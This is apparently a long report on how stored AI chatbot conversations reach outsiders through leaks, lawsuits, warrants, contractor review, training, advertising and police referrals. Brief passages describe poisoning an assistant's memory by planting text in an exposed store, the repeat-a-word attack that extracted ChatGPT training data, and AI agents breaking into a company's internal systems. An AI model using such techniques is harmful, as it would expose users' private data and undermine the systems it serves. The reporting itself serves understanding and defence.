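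This reliance on hardware is a weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the data centre's operator has that access, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator too. How much this matters for Private Inference depends on its hardware and on who can physically reach the machines.

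Attestation is also limited because it only identifies the program that is running. A program that has a flaw or deliberately sends out data can still have a valid fingerprint, so customers need someone they trust to inspect the code. Each update changes the fingerprint and requires another inspection, which an urgent security fix may not leave time for. If a safety classifier runs inside the isolated area and sends out alerts, customers likewise need to know exactly what an alert can contain.

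### Which protections consumers do not get

These protections are for businesses. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Axios reported in August that PSP was not designed for people on those plans either. Anthropic already stored conversations from its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, so the June rule changed nothing for people on them. They cannot keep their chats in their own storage account or hold the encryption key.

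Human review also works differently for consumers. A bank that uses EFS with fully automated review can have its own trained staff look into every flag. When the system flags a ChatGPT user, OpenAI's employees or an outside contractor may read the conversation, and the user has no say in who reads it. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, outside moderation companies receive only flagged material, and the contractor's platform keeps samples only for the period of the review.

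People who use an AI system through a business depend on that business's choices about data retention. A customer of the pharmacy chain could benefit from ZDR if the pharmacy obtained it, but would probably never learn whether it had.

Starting with businesses is practical because a business such as a bank has a security team to investigate alerts. Someone with a personal account has nobody to send them to, and if that person is the attacker, an alert would only warn them. Private Inference has less of this difficulty because it protects prompts during processing regardless of who sent them. OpenAI intends to extend it, and its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes plans for private inference and storage in ChatGPT and future consumer devices. The company has not announced when consumers will get them, or who would review a flag on a conversation that its own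 staff cannot read.

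## How stored conversations reach outsiders

Most consumers' conversations sit in databases that the AI company and anyone else who gets in can read. Outsiders have also obtained conversations lawfully, through civil lawsuits and police warrants. How much they get depends largely on how much the company kept.

### The Chat & Ask AI database

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app with more than 50 million claimed users. It passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has no model of its own. Knutsson (2026) points out in *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* that the app itself stores the conversations.

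In early 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an independent security researcher who goes by Harry had found a way into that store and had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Each user's file held their complete chat history with timestamps, the name they had given the chatbot, and the model and settings they had chosen. Users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine.

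The app's developer, Codeway, used Firebase, a Google platform that gives apps storage and a login system. Each app's developer writes the rules for who may read which records. With Codeway's set-up, anyone could easily become an "authenticated" user, and any authenticated user could get into the storage. A sound rule would also check that a record belongs to the person asking for it. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a common and even simpler version of the mistake, in which anyone who knows a project's web address can read, change or delete its data. If outsiders can change stored conversations, they can also poison an assistant's memory by planting text for it to consult later.

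To check the scope, Harry extracted and analysed a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users, roughly 0.24% of all users. The sample could confirm that the records were real conversations and show what each file contained, but the total still depends on his account of the database. The sample had about 17 messages per user, compared with 12 in the whole database. A larger share of heavy users in the sample would explain the difference.

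Harry's sample is the only part of the data that anyone is known to have copied. Codeway did not answer Knutsson's request for comment before publication, so it is unclear whether someone else had found the database first.

Codeway reportedly fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing about it. Harry built a tool to look for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned. The mistake is clearly common, but we can't conclude that half of all apps have it without knowing how he chose those 200.

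The model makers' privacy rules would not have helped. Even if Codeway had signed a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with every maker, the app would still have had its own copy of the conversations.

### Other causes, and what was actually taken

The number of records that outsiders could have opened is often far larger than the number anyone is known to have copied.

| Incident | What outsiders could reach | What they are known to have obtained |
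|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | About 300 million messages | About a million messages, copied by the researcher |
| Bondu, January 2026 | More than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats | Only what two researchers viewed to prove the flaw, by the company's account |
| Vyro, 2025 | 116 GB of live logs from three apps | Unknown |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Part of a supplier's systems | Names, email addresses and similar details of OpenAI users, but no chats |
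| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some sales, personnel and IT systems | Meeting transcripts, pay details and internal messages, but no chats with Claude |

*Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes two security flaws at Bondu, which sells an AI toy for children aged three to nine. The first was that the staff's control panel let in anyone with a Google account. About half an hour after he started looking, Thacker's friend Joel Margolis noticed a web address in the site's security settings that led to the panel. The two men could read the transcript of every conversation, along with children's names and birth dates, their relatives' names and the goals their parents had set. The second flaw let them fetch any child's profile by guessing its ID.

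Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report, although Margolis had first emailed its support team more than two hours earlier. The company then checked its access logs and found no unauthorised visits except the researchers' own. This is better evidence than exists for Chat & Ask AI, and Bondu had it only because it recorded who opened the panel. Outsiders must still rely on the company's account of the logs. In a letter to Bondu, US senator Hassan (2026) asked for the basis of any such finding, and how long the company keeps transcripts and why.

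The flaw was accidental, but Bondu had partly chosen how much data it exposed. The toy used earlier conversations as context for new ones, so Bondu had a reason to store them. The company automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, but the panel kept a transcript of every session. Every employee had access because the whole team shared customer support work, so a criminal could also have got in by tricking or bribing any one of them. The OECD's *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* reports that another toy maker, Miko, left thousands of its toys' spoken replies to children in a public database.

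Vyro AI, a developer based in Pakistan, leaked activity logs through an unprotected server, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025). The server ran Elasticsearch, a tool for storing and quickly searching large amounts of data. Search engines had indexed the server as early as February 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025), but researchers at the news site Cybernews did not report the leak until around September. The server held only a few days of logs, but these included authentication tokens, which prove to an app that a user has already logged in. Someone who copied a token could have taken over the account and read years of older chats.

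Some leaks come from a feature that works more or less as designed. In August 2025, conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and Grok appeared in Google search results because of a flawed sharing feature.

Attackers can also steal user data from an AI company's suppliers, as happened at Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used to study how people used its API website. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel learned that an attacker had exported a dataset, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI a copy. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the contents as names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker got no chats or passwords. OpenAI first described the victims as API users, then clarified in December that they also included some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API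 site. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned people to expect phishing, fake messages that criminals can make more convincing with such details. If someone were deceived by one, the attacker could still get into their account and read their chats.

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited weaknesses in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a product Anthropic was using. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and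 that it had no evidence of other intruders. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the intrusion did not touch customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. The intruders got into ordinary office systems but apparently no further, which is mildly reassuring about stored conversations. But Slack messages and meeting notes can also contain customers' information, for instance when staff discuss a support case, and the retention rules for conversations don't cover these copies.

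### How retention sets the size of the loss

A company that deletes each conversation after a set number of days holds that many days' worth at any time. At a million conversations a day, that is 30 million with a 30-day limit and 365 million with a one-year limit. A thief who copies everything once therefore gets about 12 times as many conversations under the one-year limit.

If the thief keeps copying for t days, the total becomes n × (R + t). The following figures assume the thief copies every conversation.

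| Retention period | One visit | Access for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 million | 95 million |
| 30 days | 30 million | 120 million |
| 1 year | 365 million | 455 million |
| No deletion, after 3 years | 1,095 million | 1,185 million |

Short retention works very well against a single theft but much less well against continuing access. Vyro's logs covered only a few days at a time, but anyone who came back every few days from February onwards could have collected months of them. A company that wants to limit its losses therefore has to find intruders quickly as well as delete old data.

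The last row of the table is the realistic one for consumers who never delete their chats. Longer storage also exposes more of each person's life. Someone who writes once a week has about four conversations in a 30-day store and 52 in a one-year store.

Total counts can also mislead when a company stores its most sensitive conversations longest. Suppose automated checks flag one conversation in a thousand and the company keeps these for two years, the maximum Anthropic allows itself. At a million conversations a day, that store would hold 730,000. A blackmailer would probably prefer it to a store of 30 million because it would be full of conversations about violence, self-harm and crime, even though some would have been flagged by mistake.

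### The order to keep deleted chats

The law can also force companies to keep and hand over conversations. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery, and neither may destroy evidence in the meantime.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for building AI systems with its articles. The federal court in Manhattan has since combined 16 copyright lawsuits, including suits by other newspapers and many authors. ChatGPT conversations matter in these cases because they can show whether the chatbot repeats news articles or replaces them.

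On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI complied immediately but did not tell users until 5 June. For about three weeks, people kept deleting chats, believing the company would erase them.

The plaintiffs argued that deleted chats might contain copied articles. This is plausible, because a person who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall may well delete the evidence. OpenAI called the demand speculative and disproportionate, and said it conflicted with its privacy promises. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang described the order as temporary and asked for a plan to use a sample to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according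 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

Whether users could still delete their conversations depended on their contract. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order to preserve conversations applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also exempted API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI stored none of their conversations. If a pharmacy had built its assistant on the API without ZDR, OpenAI had to keep the customers' questions about their medicines, even if those customers had never heard of the lawsuit.

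OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing a limited set of chats from April to September 2025 because the plaintiffs continued to demand them, but it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The set probably starts in April because chats deleted that month had not yet been erased when the order arrived in May. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and said it would not give them to the Times or the court at that time.

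No outsider is known to have read a chat because of the preservation order. But the order increased the harm a theft could do, and it kept chats that users thought they could delete. If people have a million chats a day and delete a tenth of them, an order lasting 136 days, as this one did, would preserve about 13.6 million conversations that users had chosen to delete.

### The demand for 20 million conversations

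The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts the first demand at 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with personal details removed. The plaintiffs accepted it but reserved the right to ask for more.

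In October OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations.

OpenAI's main objection was that nearly all of these conversations have nothing to do with the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI cites the plaintiffs' concession that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample (200 to 1,200 conversations) might support their claim of word-for-word copying. The company warned of "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" ordered by a federal district court. A spokesperson for the Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymised samples and limited their use through a protective order.

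Stein sided with the plaintiffs on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning:

- Conversations that contain no news articles can still be relevant. OpenAI relies on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, and a broad sample can show what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with newspapers.
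- Users' privacy had enough protection from the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, the removal of personal details, and the protective order.
- OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein found that users' privacy interests were weaker here because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that it could lawfully keep them.
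- A court does not have to choose the least intrusive way of producing evidence.

The first point is strong because conversations chosen for mentioning the Times can't show how ChatGPT affects the news market. A search run by the defendant is also hard to trust because the other side can't check what it missed.

The privacy reasoning is less convincing. A sample of 20 million looks small beside tens of billions, but its relative size does not protect a person whose conversation is in it. "Voluntarily" also overstates the choice users had, since they could not use the service without OpenAI receiving their words. Removing names and passwords helps, though someone who describes their divorce, their job and their town may still be recognisable to a reader who knows them. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) raises a similar doubt and concludes that the protection depends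 entirely on what the user revealed.

Limits on who can see the conversations and which ones are included reduce the danger. Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants may see them, and they may not publish them outside the court process. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs. Deletion therefore protected people during the period the sample covers, but the 2025 order removed that protection for a few months.

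On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to remove personal details. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. They are therefore more likely to contain copied text. If the sets don't overlap, the orders now cover 108 million conversations, including the earlier sample, which is close to the 120 million OpenAI had resisted producing.

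The dispute returned to deletion in July 2026, when the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations so that nobody could search them. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

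If a company keeps conversations, a court may order it to produce them, and if it deletes them once a lawsuit is under way, the other side may accuse it of destroying evidence. Users are safest when the company was already deleting conversations on a short schedule before anyone sued. OpenAI has also promised to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's own device, which would leave it with much less readable text to hand over.

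### Warrants and legal privilege

A police warrant usually covers far fewer people than the order in the Times case, but it targets specific people, so removing names would defeat its purpose. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US authorities the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for account details. Companies also report some users to the police on their own initiative.

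The first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025, when Thomas Brewster reported on it in Forbes. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the person who ran a group of child abuse sites. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts and replies. The warrant asked OpenAI to identify the user who had typed those prompts. Investigators eventually identified a suspect by other means, but the request shows a new use for stored prompts. Police usually request the records of a particular person, whereas here they had a few lines of text and wanted to know who wrote them, which a company can determine only if it has kept the text in a searchable form.

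Brewster also gave OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2024. Governments asked the company for user information or content 71 times, and it provided information from 132 accounts. These numbers are far smaller than the millions of conversations in the copyright case, but they are two years old and chatbot use has grown greatly since, so they are a poor guide to the present.

Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued for a new legal protection he calls "AI privilege". VentureBeat quotes him as saying that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". In February 2026, two US courts considered whether existing rules protect chats with an AI and reached different results on different facts.

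In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges used Claude to work through his possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same Manhattan court as the Times case, ruled that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the conversations were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users type and to disclose data to the authorities. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction.

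In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff hand over records of using ChatGPT to prepare a case. The work-product doctrine applied because the plaintiff was doing the legal work without a lawyer. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and did not accept that using it amounted to showing the material to the other side.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because work-product protection survives unless the material reaches an opponent or is likely to, while lawyer–client privilege requires the communication to stay confidential. Neither ruling binds other courts or creates the general protection that Altman wants. They don't protect people who ask a chatbot about a medical problem or an affair when they don't expect a lawsuit.

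Under Rakoff's reasoning, users have a weaker claim to privilege when a company reserves the right to read, keep and disclose their conversations, because it is harder for them to claim that they expected secrecy. The claim might be stronger for users of a business service with zero data retention and strict confidentiality terms. It might also be stronger for a client whose lawyer told them to use the tool, a possibility that Rakoff left open. But the copies in Heppner's case came from his own home, and no retention rule at Anthropic would have removed them.

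## Reuse of conversations for training, evaluation and advertising

Companies also use stored conversations for their own purposes. Suppose a user sends ChatGPT a photograph of a prescription and asks about the medicine's side effects. After ChatGPT answers, OpenAI still has the text and the photograph. It may train a model on them, have a contractor grade the answer, or use the conversation to choose an advertisement. Most people would call this secondary use, because they typed the question to get an answer. A company can reply that it collected the text for all these purposes from the start, since privacy policies list them in advance. OpenAI's policy, for instance, includes improving its services and conducting research, which the user may not have expected when asking about a medicine.

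### Project Lily

Project Lily is an OpenAI programme in which outside contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and grade the replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published on the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, revealed the programme using leaked internal documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of these contractors, who could see whole conversations.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) gives further details from the investigation. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question, and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. They also mark down replies in which the chatbot pretends to be human, for example by claiming to cook as a chef. They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, and they work separately from the teams that look for threats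 of harm or self-harm.

Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they get the text. It acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. According to Tech Times UK, this happens especially in shorter conversations, perhaps because a filter has less context. Each conversation also reportedly comes with a memory summary, which can cover the user's earlier prompts, hobbies and background, and possibly their location. Reviewers may need this summary to judge whether a personalised reply suits the user, but it can also reveal personal details that the user shared only in earlier chats.

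As a rough illustration, if 300 reviewers each read six conversations an hour for six hours a day, they would read 10,800 a day, or 2.7 million in a working year of 250 days. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so the chance that a reviewer reads something by a particular user in a given year would be small, at most about 0.3% on average. If the filter removes 99% of personal details and a typical conversation contains five, about 5% of conversations would still contain at least one, so reviewers would see personal details in more than 500 conversations a day.

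### What users had been told

OpenAI disclosed human review, but not everywhere a worried user might look. In June 2026, OpenAI told people on its page about using data to improve its models that it might train on their conversations, that they could opt out, and that it took steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but the page did not mention human readers.

OpenAI's help page listing its reasons for human access, including model improvement, mentions them only as "a limited number" of authorised staff and service providers. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Tech Times UK cited this policy two days after the investigation came out. Few readers would guess from "a limited number" that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, although the phrase doesn't rule it out. Cox asked someone who works with the prompts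 whether users know that people read their chats, and the person said no, though this is one insider's impression rather than a survey.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 16 September. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI has acknowledged that contractors may read conversations and that some sensitive details reach them. The claims about deception, consent and the number of conversations remain allegations. The help page should support OpenAI's defence, but the June page doesn't mention human readers, which should help the plaintiffs. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

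### Whether removing names is enough

Removing names leaves other details that can identify a person, as with the chats produced in the New York Times case. Suppose a user mentions that she is getting divorced and is a dentist in a town with 25 dentists. If one in 50 adults in the town is going through a divorce, the expected number of divorcing dentists is 0.5 (25 ÷ 50), so the two facts will usually match only her. A filter that looks for names, phone numbers and addresses would remove neither fact.

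People have been identified from much shorter texts than chatbot conversations, even with their names removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches that included her town and surname. Chatbot users often write in full sentences about their families and jobs, so their text can contain many more clues to who they are.

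The comparison with AOL overstates the danger from Project Lily in one respect. AOL's data were public, so anyone could investigate them, whereas Project Lily's reviewers are paid to grade replies and OpenAI requires confidentiality from its service providers. The risk comes mainly from a reviewer who happens to know the user, or from a leak like the one through which real prompts reached Cox.

Besides removing names, OpenAI could reduce the risk by replacing a town with a region and a job with a broad field, and by leaving out the memory summary unless the reviewer is grading personalisation. Heavy editing would make some kinds of review less reliable. A pharmacist checking dosage advice, for example, has to know the patient's age and other medicines. But Project Lily reviewers mostly grade tone and relevance, and they can recognise a condescending reply without knowing where the user lives.

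### What human readers add

Companies have good reasons to use human reviewers. Test questions written by staff may not match real use, automated judges can drift, and users' own ratings can reward flattery. A reviewer with written criteria can give a low grade to a flattering reply that the user liked. The documents Cox saw show contractors doing this work. Reducing flattery is a matter of safety as well as style, since several lawsuits allege that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o model contributed to suicides.

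The argument supports having people grade realistic conversations, but it gives less support to using conversations without their users' knowledge. If a reviewer earns $50 an hour and grades six conversations in that time, each review costs a little over $8 in pay alone, so a company could afford to offer volunteers something for their chats. Volunteers would probably hold back their most private conversations, though, and those may be where bad replies do the most harm. A developer could use volunteers' chats for routine checks of style and keep a small, closely controlled sample of other users' chats to find problems that volunteers would not reveal.

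The improvement in quality also depends on how consistently reviewers grade. One reviewer reported that Project Lily's rules change constantly and often conflict, according to Tech Times UK. If two reviewers apply different versions of a rule, their grades partly cancel out, and the company has exposed two conversations for little benefit. OpenAI could measure consistency by giving the same conversations to several reviewers, and could publish how often they agree.

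Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to Cox. This might mean reading users' chats or grading replies to prompts written for the purpose. Meta has also used contractors for human review. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said it limits the personal information they see and has rules for handling any they come across, but that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information. As with the memory summaries, nobody can judge whether a reply suits a person without knowing something about that person.

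### The reviewers' working conditions

Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour for work that one reviewer called "very rote". Some earlier workers for OpenAI earned far less. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed through the outsourcing firm Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text. They read graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material, and one described recurring visions afterwards.

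The two jobs are hard to compare. The Kenyan workers' job was to label disturbing text, much of it apparently from the internet, while Project Lily's reviewers grade the style of replies to ordinary users. They probably see less of the worst material because they work separately from the safety teams, but they can't avoid it entirely, since people who use ChatGPT as a therapist also write about abuse and suicide. A reviewer who reads such a message may be unable to help because the user's name has been removed. The Kenyan case is good evidence that reading this material can harm people, but it does not show how often Project Lily's reviewers encounter it or how they cope.

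Confidentiality rules protect users from gossip and leaks. OpenAI limits access to people who need it and requires its authorised staff to take security and privacy training first. But strict secrecy can stop reviewers from reporting bad working conditions or careless handling of chats. The public learned how Project Lily worked from leaked documents, which also showed users' prompts to an outsider. A company could let reviewers complain to an independent auditor who is allowed to see the material, so that they don't have to choose between silence and a leak.

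### Defaults and opt-outs for training

Human reviewers read a sample of conversations, while training can use far more. Whether OpenAI trains on conversations by default depends on the type of account. A nurse's question about a medicine may therefore enter the training data if she asks it from a personal account at home and stay out if she uses the hospital's account.

OpenAI's training opt-out has several gaps. It applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The company added this warning to its page between March and June 2026. Codex, its coding tool, has a separate control for training on a user's full working environment, and the ChatGPT setting does not change it. Temporary chats are not used for training, but saving one turns it into an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings.

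Other developers also leave users much of the work of protecting their privacy. When Anthropic introduced its model-improvement setting in 2025, the notice it showed existing users had the setting already switched on. Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot warned that people read some chats, and that the company could keep the reviewed copies for up to three years even if users deleted their activity. Careful users therefore have to check each service's rules separately, and again when they change.

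The defaults are especially contentious for children. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, *Doe v. OpenAI*, in a federal court in California. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports their allegation that the company took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it. The next day, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and secondarily of collecting and using children's data without proper consent and doing too little to find out which users were children. No court has yet established these claims, and they do not depend on Project Lily.

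### How a model can repeat private text

During training, a model learns to give a higher probability to the text it sees. For common phrases, this teaches it general patterns. A phone number follows no pattern that the model could learn from other text, so the model can predict it better only by storing some of it in its weights, which researchers call memorisation.

The probability that a model produces a whole ten-digit number after a given lead-in is the product of the probabilities of its digits:

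P(number) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first digit, p₂ is the probability of the correct second digit given the first, and so on. If the number was not in the training data, each probability is about 0.1 and the product is one in ten billion. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so anyone who types the right lead-in would get the number about one time in three. Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times, so a person who pastes the same CV into fifty chats is more exposed than someone who mentions a number once.

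In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders can extract memorised text from a commercial product. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes produced text from its training data instead. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word, confirming the matches against a huge collection of public web text. This showed that the model had memorised web pages, but not whether it had also memorised private chats, because outsiders don't have those chats for comparison. OpenAI has since replaced that model.

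A membership-inference attack is meant only to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. It can still do harm, for example by confirming that someone discussed a certain illness. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong attacks of this kind on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for typical text, but a few unusual passages may be much easier to detect than the average suggests.

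The risk also depends on how developers use the chats. They often train only on the assistant's reply and use the prompt as context. Training then does little to make the model memorise a phone number in the prompt unless the reply repeats it, as it would when drafting a letter or correcting a CV. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score for its reply, which carries much less information about the user's exact words. Training on conversations is therefore probably less likely to reveal a random user's details than a leak of the stored chats. But a company can't easily remove one person's text from a trained model, while it can close an unprotected database within hours.

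### Advertising based on conversations

Advertising gives a company a different reason to study conversations, because a chat can reveal what someone wants to buy and why. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it showed them. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company said it would not target people using subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first. People elsewhere could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could opt out completely only by not talking to the assistant.

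Excluding sensitive subjects from ad targeting is a useful protection, but the program has to recognise them. A question about gentle walks may come from a keen hiker or from someone recovering from heart surgery. If the program treats the second person's question as being about a hobby, the advertisements may still reflect that person's health.

OpenAI collects advertising data, purchase data and information about interests on Free and Go users. It uses the data from advertisers to measure how well the advertisements work. Under the European policy, it can also use such data to choose more relevant advertisements. In Europe, a purchase from a pharmacy that advertises on ChatGPT could therefore affect which advertisements a person sees, even if they never mentioned the purchase in a chat.

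OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. This is an important limit, but advertisers can still learn about users through targeting. Suppose a law firm pays for an advertisement that appears only when people discuss divorce. The firm sees no conversations, but it can infer that anyone who clicks has probably been asking about divorce. If that person then fills in a form with their name, the firm can link the inference to the name. Broader targeting reduces this risk but makes the advertisement less valuable to the firm.

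### The web-tracker lawsuits

Two lawsuits from May 2026 allege that information about chats reached advertising companies through trackers, a route unrelated to Project Lily's human reviewers. Trackers are small pieces of code that a website's owner adds to its pages to count visits and measure advertising. When someone opens a page, the code makes their browser send a message to another company, typically with the page's address or title and an identifier for the visitor. If a chat's page title describes its subject, a tracker could reveal the subject without copying the conversation.

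Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Saje Lim filed the first suit in northern California on 5 May. Lim alleges that OpenAI put Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics on the ChatGPT website, and that these tools sent users' queries and identifying information to Meta and Google without consent. Amargo Couture filed the second suit in southern California on 13 May. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing*, that complaint concerns query topics and identifying information.

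A full query might contain a diagnosis, a dose and a child's name, while its topic might be only "medicine side effects". Even a short topic can be sensitive when it is sent with an identifier that Meta or Google can match to a person's account.

Lim is asking for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, according to Top Class Actions (2026). At $5,000 each, a million violations would come to $5 billion, so the potential damages depend heavily on the size of any class. The technical claims should be easier to test than claims about what users understood, because a browser can record the messages a page sends. OpenAI may have changed its site since, so the most useful evidence would be recordings or copies of the code from the period the complaints cover.

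## Flagging users and reporting them to the police

Companies also search conversations for signs that a user may hurt someone. The user can lose their account or get a visit from the police because of what the company finds. A law enforcement referral is a report about a user that a company makes to the police on its own initiative, rather than in response to a warrant.

### From an automated flag to a police report

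OpenAI described its process on 28 April 2026:

1. Automated tools, including safety classifiers, look for signs of a violation in what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation, the text around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. In a small number of cases that point to serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
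4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user does not have to state a target, a weapon and a time for OpenAI to refer them to the police. This makes sense because few attackers would tell a chatbot all three, but it also leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit that has already happened.

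OpenAI treats suicide risk differently from threats to others. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier account of its rules, stated that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April criteria for referral also cover only harm to others.

Anthropic's safety staff can also read conversations to enforce the company's rules. Anthropic followed much the same steps in a Florida case described below. An automated system raised a flag, a person reviewed it, and the company judged the threat credible and reported it to the local police.

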